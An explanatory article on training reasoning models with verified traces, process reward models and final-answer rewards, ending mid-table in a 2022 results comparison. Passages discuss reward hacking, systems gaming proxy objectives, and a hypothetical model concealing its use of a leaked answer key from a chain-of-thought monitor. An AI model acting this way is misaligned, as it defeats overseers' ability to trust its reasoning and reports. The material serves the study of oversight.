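# Training models on verified reasoning traces versus final-answer rewards

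## What are the three ways of training, and what does each one reward?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It gets its general ability from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then train it further for particular skills, such as reasoning. Current models usually write out some working before they answer a mathematics problem. This working is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

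*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2022 researchers found models did substantially better on reasoning tasks when a prompt drew out step-by-step working, even if the prompt only added "Let's think step by step". Training on traces followed soon after, and there are three main ways to do it. Developers can have the model imitate worked solutions that someone has checked. They can let the model write its own solutions and reward each correct step. Or they can let it write its own solutions and reward it only when the final answer is right.

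To see how these differ, suppose three pens cost 2 dollars and a model is asked the price of twelve. In one trace, it calculates 12 / 3 = 4 and 4 × 2 = 8. In another, it calculates 12 − 4 = 8. Both traces reach the right answer, 8 dollars, without an arithmetic mistake, but the problem gives no reason to subtract 4. The same subtraction would give 11 dollars for fifteen pens, when the right answer is 10.

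The trace that divides and multiplies is sound, meaning its steps are correct and support the answer. The trace that subtracts is unsound. Puduppully and colleagues make this distinction with a program, using a synthetic family of word problems called iGSM for which the program has a record of every quantity and what it depends on. Their checker requires that a trace define each name before using it, compute each quantity from the inputs the problem prescribes, get the arithmetic right and finish on the quantity in question. A step that uses the wrong input fails even if that input happens to have the same value as the right one. But the checker ignores which operation combines two quantities, so a trace can pass and still end in a wrong answer, and what "verified trace" means therefore depends on the check used.

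### Copying and scoring

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simpler kind of further training. Developers give the model a problem and a target text, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make each token of the target more probable given the tokens before it. If the target is the sound pens trace, the model becomes a little more likely to write "4" after "12 / 3 =". The model learns whatever the text contains, so the quality of the examples matters a lot, and good ones take work to produce.

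In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts, which are then scored. Training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable. This requires a way to score solutions, but no worked solutions. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, says that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches form, while RL with a program as the scorer teaches judgement.

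A verifier is whatever does the scoring. It can be a few lines of code that compare the final answer with a known one, a test suite that runs a program the model has written, or another neural network. Proof checkers such as Lean are among the strictest verifiers, because they accept a formal proof only if every step follows by their rules.

SFT and RL share a basic operation, which is raising the log-probability of a text. SFT gives every target text the same positive weight, and the text usually comes from outside the model. RL uses the model's own text and weights each attempt by its advantage, a number that is positive for better attempts and negative for worse ones. So the three methods differ mostly in who writes the trace and what determines its weight.

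### The three methods on the pens problem

To train a model to imitate verified traces, developers collect solutions from people or another model and have a person or an automated system check the steps. The checker rejects the solution 12 − 4 = 8 before training starts. The model then learns from the sound solution through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and receives no reward for its own attempts.

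With step reward, a verifier scores each step of the model's solution during training. The model earns credit for 12 / 3 = 4 and for 4 × 2 = 8, but none for 12 − 4 = 8. The verifier is usually a process reward model (PRM), a network trained on step labels made by people or by automatic procedures.

With final-answer reward, the verifier looks at the 8 and nothing else. Both traces earn full marks.

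| Method | Who writes the trace | What the verifier examines | 12 / 3 = 4, 4 × 2 = 8 | 12 − 4 = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of verified traces | A person or another model | Every step, before training | Model copies it | Checker discards it |
| Step reward | The model in training | Every step, during training | Credit for both steps | No credit |
| Final-answer reward | The model in training | The final answer | Full credit | Full credit |

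OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) defines process supervision as feedback on each step and outcome supervision as feedback on the final result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) also classifies SFT on human-written traces as process-based, because the target includes every step. This groups imitation with step reward, but it helps to keep them apart, because a model that copies other people's sound solutions may not learn the same thing as one rewarded for its own.

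The outcome reward model (ORM) is a hybrid that is easy to misread. Like a PRM, it is a network that gives a score after each step, but its scores are based on final-answer information. Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM to predict whether the whole attempt would end in the right answer, and their PRM to predict whether the steps so far were correct. The subtraction trace would therefore be labelled "correct" when training the ORM but "incorrect" when training the PRM.

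### What the update does to each attempt

Most current training on final answers uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt ought to do. GRPO does without it. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt's score counts relative to the others:

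advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the pens problem. The first is the sound solution, the second is 12 − 4 = 8, the third is 12 × 2 = 24, and the fourth is 12 / 3 = 4 followed by 4 + 2 = 6. Their final-answer rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

GRPO then applies each attempt's advantage to every token in that attempt. The tokens of 12 − 4 = 8 therefore get the same reinforcement as those of the sound solution. GRPO also pushes down the last attempt's correct opening, 12 / 3 = 4, while pushing up the identical text at the start of the sound solution. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) lists this as a basic limitation of the method because a uniform advantage assigns no credit to individual steps.

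If only the reward changes, so that an attempt earns a reward only when it is sound from start to finish, the four rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The sound attempt gets about +1.73 and each of the other three gets about −0.58. Training now makes the subtraction trace less likely, whereas the earlier reward made it more likely.

*DeepSeekMath* also gives a version of GRPO for step rewards. This version normalises the step scores across the group, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. The four attempts contain six steps. A perfect judge that marks each step 1 or 0 would give 1 and 1 to the sound attempt, 0 to the subtraction, 0 to 12 × 2, and 1 and 0 to the last attempt. The mean and standard deviation are again both 0.5.

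| Attempt | Final answer: reward and advantage | Fully sound: reward and advantage | Step scores, and advantage of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 3 = 4; 4 × 2 = 8 | 1, +1 | 1, +1.73 | 1 and 1; +2 and +1 |
| 12 − 4 = 8 | 1, +1 | 0, −0.58 | 0; −1 |
| 12 × 2 = 24 | 0, −1 | 0, −0.58 | 0; −1 |
| 12 / 3 = 4; 4 + 2 = 6 | 0, −1 | 0, −0.58 | 1 and 0; 0 and −1 |

With step scores, the good first step of the last attempt gets a score of zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it, and penalizes 4 + 2 instead.

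GRPO learns from a group of attempts only when their rewards differ. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show this for rewards of 0 and 1. If k of G attempts succeed, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(k(G − k)) / G, and the size of the update is proportional to it. Both are zero when all attempts succeed or all fail. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, that happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is about two groups in three when p = 0.9 and G = 4. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups that produce no update at 44 per cent for groups of eight.

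If all four attempts now end in 8, two by division and two by subtraction, the final-answer rewards are all 1 and the advantages are all zero, so the pens problem no longer trains the model against subtraction. A reward for fully sound solutions would still give the division attempts an advantage of +1 and the subtraction attempts −1.

Final-answer reward may still produce sound reasoners. The model trains on many thousands of problems, and subtracting four fails on most of them, so a bad method should earn less reward than a good one over a whole training run. How well this works depends on how often bad methods reach right answers and whether the training set includes problems on which they fail. Answering that takes experiments rather than a single worked problem.

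### Expert iteration belongs to either side

Expert iteration falls between SFT and RL. Uesato and colleagues describe it as alternating between two operations, policy improvement and distillation. Policy improvement uses the current model to sample or search for solutions and keeps those that pass some filter. Distillation then fine-tunes the model on them. Unlike GRPO, expert iteration gives rejected solutions no negative weight and only leaves them out of the training data.

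Everything turns on the filter. Uesato and colleagues tried three on grade-school word problems, with 96 samples each time:

- Keep full solutions whose final answer is right. This is the method known as STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner.
- Keep the full solution with the highest ORM score.
- Generate 96 candidates for the next step, keep the one the PRM scores highest, and continue from there until the answer.

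On the pens problem, the final-answer filter keeps both traces for the next round of training. A good PRM would reject the subtraction trace at its first step. So "we fine-tuned on the model's own filtered solutions" can describe training on verified traces or training on final answers, depending on whether the filter checked the steps or only the answer.

### Why safety researchers cared

The case for supervising reasoning rather than results predates today's reasoning models. Stuhlmüller and Byun made it in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), a post explaining the research programme of Ought, the organisation then building the research assistant Elicit.

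Their main argument is that a system is less likely to game its objective when people understand what each of its parts does and have approved them on that basis. Nobody can write down an objective like "cause no side effects that people would dislike if they understood them", so developers train on stand-ins, which do not fully separate things that are good from things that seem good. More capable systems optimise the stand-in harder. If corrupting a sensor or an institution is the easiest way to a high score, enough optimisation will eventually find it.

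Stuhlmüller and Byun also argued that judging the reasoning is the only option for decade-long forecasts, policy decisions or theoretical research, where the outcome arrives too late to train on, if it arrives at all. They also worried about lock-in. Developers can nearly always improve a system on a given metric by training it end to end, but doing so muddles the roles of its parts and is hard to reverse. They conceded that the history of machine learning mostly favours training on outcomes. One commenter asked why maintainers would keep the parts legible when, in any real deployment, they would be under strong pressure to optimise for the outcome metric.

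OpenAI applied a narrower version of the argument to mathematics in 2023. Its researchers wrote that a reward for each step directly encourages the model to follow reasoning that people endorse, whereas outcome supervision "may reward an unaligned process". This version is weaker in one respect, because Stuhlmüller and Byun assumed supervisors who understand the work. A PRM is a learned imitation of such supervisors, which training can also exploit.

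That weakness helps explain why *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe, replaced the learned model of human preference that RL for language models had mostly relied on. It instead used a function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably right and zero otherwise. *Tulu 3* named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and presents it as a simplified form of earlier bootstrapping methods such as STaR.

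*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO and no prior SFT. Training rewarded correct answers and putting the reasoning between designated tags, but not the content of the reasoning. Over training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a high-school competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks, whether they scored outcomes or steps, because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large-scale training, where a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Ought had much the same concern, but it recommended supervising the reasoning process.

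The approach spread, and Puduppully and colleagues note that the prominent published recipes mainly reward outcomes and leave step-level feedback unused. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats RLVR as the base for further methods. Few finished models, however, use only one of the three training methods. DeepSeek followed R1-Zero with R1, which was trained with SFT on thousands of readable example traces, then RL, then SFT on filtered samples, and then more RL.

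### Sound, legible, monitorable

People often confuse three properties of a trace when they argue about these methods. Soundness is whether the steps are correct and support the answer. Legibility is how easily a person or a weaker model can follow the text. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from the trace what the model is doing, including any misconduct.

A trace can be sound, readable, or useful for monitoring without being either of the other two. Suppose a model has seen a leaked answer key and an observer wants to catch it copying. The model might write the correct division and multiplication in a private shorthand that mixes two languages and never mentions the key. That trace is sound, but it is hard to read and doesn't reveal the copying. The model might instead write, in clear English, that four of the twelve pens come free and so the price is 12 − 4 = 8. That is easy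 to follow, but the reasoning is wrong and doesn't reveal the copying either. Or it might write a jumble of fragments that contains no valid argument but includes the words "key says 8", which a simple text search would find.

Measurements indicate that getting answers right and writing a trace that others can use are different skills. Researchers do not agree on how to define legibility. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) propose testing it by showing a weaker model part of a trace and seeing whether it can finish the problem. They compared twelve models, using only problems that all the strong models had answered correctly. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model overall but came eleventh on this test.

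Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, define monitorability as requiring that a monitor detect the target behaviour better than a baseline on cases it has not seen. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the trace. In one of their cases, a model analysed a piece of C code and explained, plausibly, that null characters inside a text would make the program reserve too little memory. A jury of three OpenAI models, given the code, the trace and the reference answer, unanimously accepted the analysis. Two human reviewers rejected it because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. Across 59 such analyses, the jury matched the human verdict 42 per cent of the time, whereas always giving the most common verdict would have matched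 it 53 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues treat faithfulness, which is whether the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer, as a separate question. A model could write out the sound solution to the pens problem word for word and still have reached its answer of 8 in some other way.

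## Where do step scores come from, and what do they add?

A final-answer reward needs only one label per problem, which the answer key supplies, while a step reward needs a score for every step of the solution. Since 2023 researchers have obtained step scores from people, repeated sampling, other language models and, indirectly, the answer key. These sources differ enormously in cost and also in what they measure. Several of the cheap ones estimate whether a solution will reach the correct answer rather than whether its steps are correct.

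### Human annotation

PRM800K is the set of human step labels that later methods are usually compared with. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues built it at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), using solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line. Annotators marked each step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, for example technically valid but misleading.

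Labelers stop at the first negative step. This keeps the work close to grading a whole solution without an answer key, since a grader also has to find a mistake to show that a solution is wrong. The training set has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about eleven labels per solution. The PRM learns to predict the label at the end of each step. Its score for a whole solution is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct, so a solution with two steps at 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72.

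Annotators' time was scarce, and a PRM learns little from a solution with an obvious blunder. Lightman and colleagues so kept retraining their PRM and showed annotators the wrong-answer solutions it currently rated highest. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these. They lacked the resources to test this choice at full scale, so they ran a smaller simulation in which their largest PRM labeled solutions in place of the annotators. Choosing convincing solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random.

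The selection also skews the data heavily towards solutions with wrong answers, so annotators seldom saw solutions like the pens one, 12 − 4 = 8, where bad reasoning leads to the right number.

### Sampled completions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with an answer key and a lot of computing. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To estimate it, a model called the completer takes the problem and the solution up to and including that step, and finishes the solution N times. A program then checks the answers:

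step score = completions that reach the right answer / N

This share is the soft label. The hard label is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 if none does. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains on soft labels, while Wang and colleagues used hard labels for convenience, with N = 8.

Suppose a completer gives these results on the pens problem, where three pens cost 2 dollars and twelve pens cost 8:

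| Opening step | Correct reasoning? | Completions ending in 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 3 = 4 | Yes | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 12 / 2 = 6 | No | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 12 − 4 = 8 | No | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |

After 12 / 3 = 4, six completions multiply by 2 and two add 2 by mistake. After 12 / 2 = 6, which divides by the price, seven completions continue to a wrong answer and one corrects the error by starting again. The soft label separates these two steps well, but the hard label gives both a 1 because it requires only one correct completion.

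The subtraction gets a perfect score under both labels because the right number has already been written down and every completion copies it. The formula measures the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point, and a wrong step can leave that chance high. The opposite error occurs on hard problems, where a correct step can score 0 out of 8 because the completer isn't good enough to finish.

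Sampling more completions makes the hard label more likely to mark a bad step as good. If a completion recovers from a bad step one time in eight, the chance that at least one of N completions recovers is 1 − (7/8)^N, which is 41 per cent for N = 4, 66 per cent for N = 8 and 88 per cent for N = 16. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern when they hand-labelled 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With their largest completer, hard labels were right 86 per cent of the time at N = 4 and less often as N grew, a decline they attributed to false positives. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as N grew.

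The labels were still good enough to train on. Wang and colleagues used them to build a PRM and then trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, with PPO and a reward at the end of each step. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent, compared with 81.8 per cent using an ORM that scored only the whole solution. On MATH it rose from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent, compared with 31.3 per cent using the ORM. The correctness labels for both reward models came from the answer key, so the step scores added feedback at more points in each solution but no outside knowledge of which steps are sound.

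### Searching for the first error

Sampling takes a lot of computation. A ten-step solution with eight completions per step needs 80 completions, and Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, put the total computation at 38.8 times that of training an ORM.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, cut the cost with an algorithm called OmegaPRM. It relies on the same observation as PRM800K, that a PRM needs labels only up to the first error, and it looks for that error by binary search:

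1. Take a solution with a wrong answer and sample k completions from its midpoint.
2. If any completion succeeds, assume the first half is correct and search the second half.
3. If none succeeds, search the first half.
4. Repeat until the remaining piece is as short as a single step.

For a solution of M steps, this takes about k log₂ M completions instead of kM. With 16 steps and k = 8, that is 32 instead of 128. OmegaPRM also stores its completions in a tree and starts new searches from them. It prioritises completions that failed from a point where most others succeeded, much as Lightman and colleagues favoured convincing mistakes. With the same amount of computation, Luo and colleagues got 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from the exhaustive method. They trained on 1.5 million of the 15 million.

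The search relies on the assumption that one success means every earlier step is correct, and the subtraction trace is a counterexample. It also needs problems with known answers. Luo and colleagues report that Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 51 to 69.4 per cent when the PRM weighted a vote among 64 solutions. A plain majority vote among 64 solutions scored 67.2 per cent, so the PRM itself added about two points.

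### What the Qwen team found

Alibaba's Qwen team first built a PRM from sampled completions, the usual method, and the results were poor. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) then compared three sources of labels: sampling, a language model (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) judging each step of the same solutions, and PRM800K.

They tested the resulting PRMs on ProcessBench and in a best-of-8 test. In ProcessBench, a judge must find the first wrong step in each solution or conclude that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on flawless ones, so a judge that approves everything scores zero. In the best-of-8 test, the PRM picks one of eight solutions to each problem and is scored only on whether that solution's final answer is correct.

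| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1, average | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9 |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. The best-of-8 differences are small, and all three PRMs scored below the 66.2 of a majority vote. The ProcessBench differences are large and come from the hard problems. Sampling gave the best labels for grade-school arithmetic, where the completer is reliable, and by far the worst for olympiad problems.

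Zhang and colleagues argue that sampling trains a value model, which predicts future success, although the aim was to judge the current step. They explain the reversed ranking by noting that models often reach right answers through flawed steps, especially on harder problems. A PRM that correctly marks down such solutions can therefore score lower in best-of-8.

The clearest evidence comes from ProcessBench solutions that have the right answer but contain a wrong step. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's published data found the error in 1.2 per cent of the 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems, and one trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2 per cent. The second rate is still low, perhaps partly because PRM800K contains few solutions with right answers. Several public PRMs also gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40 per cent of solutions, which suggests that their scores mostly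 reflected the answer.

To fix this, the team kept a solution only when sampling and the judge placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40 per cent of the data, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. With a larger filtered set, the released 7-billion-parameter PRM reached 73.5 on ProcessBench and found 56.0 per cent of the errors in those 259 solutions.

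Researchers still disagree about whether hard or soft labels work better. Zhang and colleagues found that hard labels were clearly better after filtering, but that there was no real difference before it. Luo and colleagues found soft labels better, with 70.1 per cent step accuracy against 63.3 per cent for hard labels. The two teams filtered their data differently and used different tests, so the best choice probably depends on how noisy the labels are.

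### A language model as judge

A judge model can label every step in one pass through a solution, whereas sampling needs eight completions from each step. The judge also doesn't strictly need an answer key. But its mistakes end up in the labels, and a PRM trained on them can be less accurate than the judge itself. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2 on ProcessBench when Zhang and colleagues used it directly, while the smaller PRM trained on its labels scored 46.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model not specifically trained as a PRM, scored 87.9.

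A strong reasoning model may already judge mathematical steps better than a purpose-built PRM, but running it on every attempt during RL takes a lot of compute. Judges can also do much worse outside mathematics, as the jury that assessed explanations of C code did.

### Step scores hidden in an answer-trained model

Yuan and colleagues found a way to get step scores with no step labels and no completions. Their implicit PRM consists of two language models that start out identical. One stays fixed as a reference, and the other learns from solutions marked right or wrong. The reward for a whole solution is

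reward = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference)

where β is a constant. Training raises this reward for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the rest. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step, and each term serves as that step's reward. If the trained model gives 12 / 3 = 4 a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, the step earns β log 2. If the subtraction has gone from 0.1 to 0.05, it earns −β log 2.

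Yuan and colleagues proved that the running total after any step equals a kind of average of the final reward over the ways the reference model might continue. This average lies between the plain mean, which corresponds to the soft label, and the maximum, which corresponds to the hard label. The implicit PRM is thus meant to estimate the same quantity as sampling, but it takes no more work to train than an ORM. Like sampling, it gives a high reward to a step that often precedes right answers, whether or not the step is valid. The equality they proved holds for any two models, so it does not guarantee that training has produced useful scores.

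*AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier on final answers, tracks the verifier's confidence from step to step, and labels a sharp drop as an error.

In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui and colleagues (2025) introduced PRIME, which uses implicit rewards in RL and derives the step rewards from answer labels while the model trains. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the model makes several attempts at a problem, and the advantage combines the step rewards with the final-answer reward. The baseline for each attempt comes from the other attempts in its group, and PRIME does not divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does.

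Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, PRIME improved on the SFT version by an average of 15.1 per cent across reasoning benchmarks. The resulting model surpassed Qwen's own instruction-tuned model on seven benchmarks with a tenth of the training data. But PRIME also uses a final-answer reward, so the gain over the SFT version does not show how much the step rewards contributed. According to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), PRIME works only where the outcome is either right or wrong.

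### Step judgement as a by-product

The implicit PRM gives no written explanation of why a step is wrong. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that does. In their method, TIPS, a model reads a problem and a solution, reasons about the solution in writing, labels every step and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. The reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise. Nobody checks the step labels, but the reward applies to the whole response, so if careful checking of steps leads to better verdicts, training reinforces the checking too.

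Training this way on only 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM scores 78.3, and GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, used as judges without extra training, score 79.4 and 79.3. Only o1-mini scored higher than the trained model. An implicit PRM built on a related Qwen3 model scored 26.7 when trained on the same 3,200 solutions and 41.5 when trained on 197,000.

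The gain seems to come from the written reasoning. Training raised the sibling model's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when the model wrote out its reasoning before labeling, and by 0.7 points when it gave only labels.

Fan and colleagues support the method with an inequality from information theory:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the written reasoning Z carries about the true step labels Y, beyond what the model's initial representation R of the problem and solution already contains. The terms on the right are the uncertainty about the true outcome D before reasoning, a penalty for the judge's error rate P_e, and the uncertainty about D that remains once all the step labels are known. Suppose the outcome starts as a coin flip (1 bit of uncertainty), the judge errs 10 per cent of the time (a penalty of 0.47 bits), and the step labels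 fully determine the outcome. The reasoning must then carry at least 0.53 bits about the steps.

This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because a judge could supply those 0.53 bits by knowing only that there is a mistake, not where it is. Fan and colleagues saw something close to this with an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its verdicts on outcomes improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell.

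The benefit was also smaller for agents that use tools, where the thinking model's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7 to 49.1 per cent. An agent often fails because it didn't take a necessary action, in which case there may be no wrong step to find. Lucky solutions are also a problem, because a judge that finds the bad subtraction and rejects the whole pens solution gets no reward if the outcome label comes from an answer key.

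### The credit assignment argument

Researchers put this effort into step scores partly because they believe step rewards make learning easier. Step rewards address credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a long attempt were responsible for its result. Under final-answer reward, a good step in a failed attempt is penalized along with the rest, and it takes many attempts to show that the step tends to appear in successful ones. This gets harder as traces get longer, because there are more steps to tell apart. A step reward can locate the mistake after one attempt.

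Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from final answers instead of step scores increases the data needed by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. Earlier analyses had allowed for an exponential increase.

Their construction is simple. Take a set of attempts with only their total rewards, and find the per-step reward function whose sums best match those totals, by least squares. Then fill in the missing step rewards with this function and run any algorithm that expects them. With high probability, the error in predicting how much reward a new policy would earn is at most of the order of

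H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n the number of attempts, |R| the number of candidate reward functions, δ the permitted chance of failure, and C a measure of how well the data cover what the new policy does. A policy is a model's way of choosing its next action. For a fixed error, the n that this bound requires grows with the cube of H, which is polynomial but still considerable for a long trace.

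The theorem assumes the following:

- The data are a fixed set of attempts, which one policy produced beforehand.
- The total reward is a sum of step rewards, and each of these depends only on the current state and the action taken there.
- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- Whatever the new policy does in any state, the old data contain often enough. They need not contain the same whole sequences.

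The last condition matters most. Without it, least squares could score early steps too high and late steps too low, and the errors would cancel in the total. Suppose opening A scores 0.3 too high and opening B scores 0.3 too low. For these errors to cancel, the ending would have to score 0.3 too low after A and 0.3 too high after B. But if both openings lead to the same state, the ending gets the same score after either one, so the errors show up in the totals.

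This argument is weaker for language models, because the state is normally the entire text so far. Openings A and B then never lead to the same state, so each ending can have its own compensating error. Suppose each attempt has ten steps with two options each, the old data were generated by choosing at random, and the new policy always takes the first option. If the state records only the step number, C is 2, because each choice the new policy makes appears in half the old attempts. If the state is the whole text, C is 1,024, because the new policy's final state and action appear in only one old attempt out of 1,024.

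Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss DPO, a method for training on preferences between texts. They write that in the usual token-by-token setting, their coverage condition essentially reduces to coverage of whole sequences. The exponential saving then disappears. They also leave open whether a similar transformation exists for online training, where the model learns from its own fresh attempts, as in GRPO. The theorem undermines the general claim that outcome supervision must be exponentially harder, but it does not show that final-answer RL on long reasoning traces is as efficient as RL with step rewards.

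### Why the change in success matters

Jia and colleagues' second result, which bears more directly on practice, concerns which quantity to use as a step reward when the scores come from completions. One candidate is the Q-function, the expected final reward after taking a step and letting some policy continue. The sampling formula estimates this. The other candidate is the advantage, which is the Q-function minus the expected reward before the step. If the chance of success was 4/8, a step that raises it to 6/8 has an advantage of +2/8, and a step that lowers it to 1/8 has an advantage of −3/8.

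The advantage of any policy can serve as a step reward because maximising it also maximises the original reward. In text generation, each step's advantage is the change in expected reward, so when the advantages are added over a whole attempt, the intermediate values cancel and leave the final reward minus the expected reward at the start. That starting value is the same for every attempt at the problem, so it doesn't affect which attempt is best.

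Adding up Q-values gives no such guarantee. Suppose a model must choose between two approaches to a programming task and then take one more step. The easy approach always passes 70 per cent of the tests. The hard approach passes all of them if the next step is right and none otherwise, and the current model takes the right step one time in ten. It picks each approach half the time, so its expected reward at the start is 0.4.

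| Approach | True reward | Q-values, and their sum | Advantages, and their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 |
| Hard, with the right next step | 1 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | −0.3 + 0.9 = 0.6 |

A model trained on the sum of Q-values would settle for the easy approach, whereas one trained on advantages would favour the hard one. Jia and colleagues prove only that such cases exist, not that every PRM trained on completion shares will give misleading rewards. Yuan and colleagues had already defined their implicit step reward as a difference between successive values, like an advantage, so it is less prone to this problem.

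The choice of completer policy still affects how much step rewards help. If the completer never succeeds, the advantage is zero until the final step, so the step reward reduces to a final-answer reward. A completer that recovers from every mistake also gives no information about the intermediate steps.

How the scores are combined also matters. Ordinary RL adds up the rewards that follow a step, so an imperfect PRM's errors add up too. PURE, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* also covers, instead gives every step up to the worst one the worst score and ignores later steps.

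### The reward in the theorem is not soundness

Both results of Jia and colleagues concern maximizing the final reward. They don't show whether the resulting traces are sound. If the final reward is 1 for the answer 8, then 12 − 4 = 8 is an optimal solution to the pens problem, and a perfectly estimated advantage function need not rank it below the solution that uses division and multiplication.

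The equivalence between the two kinds of supervision also depends on how "process supervision" is defined. In the theorem, step rewards add up to the final reward, so outcome data contain the same reward in less detail. Human step labels like those in PRM800K are not portions of the final reward. An annotator would mark the subtraction as wrong even though the attempt earns full reward, and splitting that reward among the steps cannot recover the mark. Seeing more attempts won't help a learner that has only the totals, unless the bad method leads to wrong answers on other problems in the training set.

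*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that precise step labels remain hard to obtain and argues for evaluating PRMs by their effect on the model they train. This makes sense, since a PRM can do well on a benchmark and still train a model poorly. But if researchers measure that effect only by final answers, a PRM that marks the subtraction correct will look as good as one that marks it wrong.

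## What happened when the signals were compared directly?

Four teams have compared the signals by changing the feedback while keeping the model and problems much the same. Two did so in 2022 and 2023, before today's reasoning models, and their results seem to conflict. The other two published in 2026 and trained small open models with GRPO.

### Grade-school problems, 2022

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K word problems. They measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of test problems the model answers incorrectly. Trace error is the share of right-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step, which includes mistakes that checking only the final answer would miss, such as 12 − 4 = 8 in the pens problem. Two people checked each of 200 right-answer solutions per model to estimate trace error.

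Some models had first learned from GSM8K's human-written solutions through SFT, while the others saw only five worked examples in the prompt. Most then went through expert iteration, which filtered their solutions by final answer, ORM or PRM. At test time each model wrote 96 solutions to a problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

| Training | Solution picked by | Final-answer error, % | Trace error, % (range) |
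|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Five examples, then final-answer RL | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| SFT, then final-answer RL | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) |
| Five examples, then final-answer RL | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
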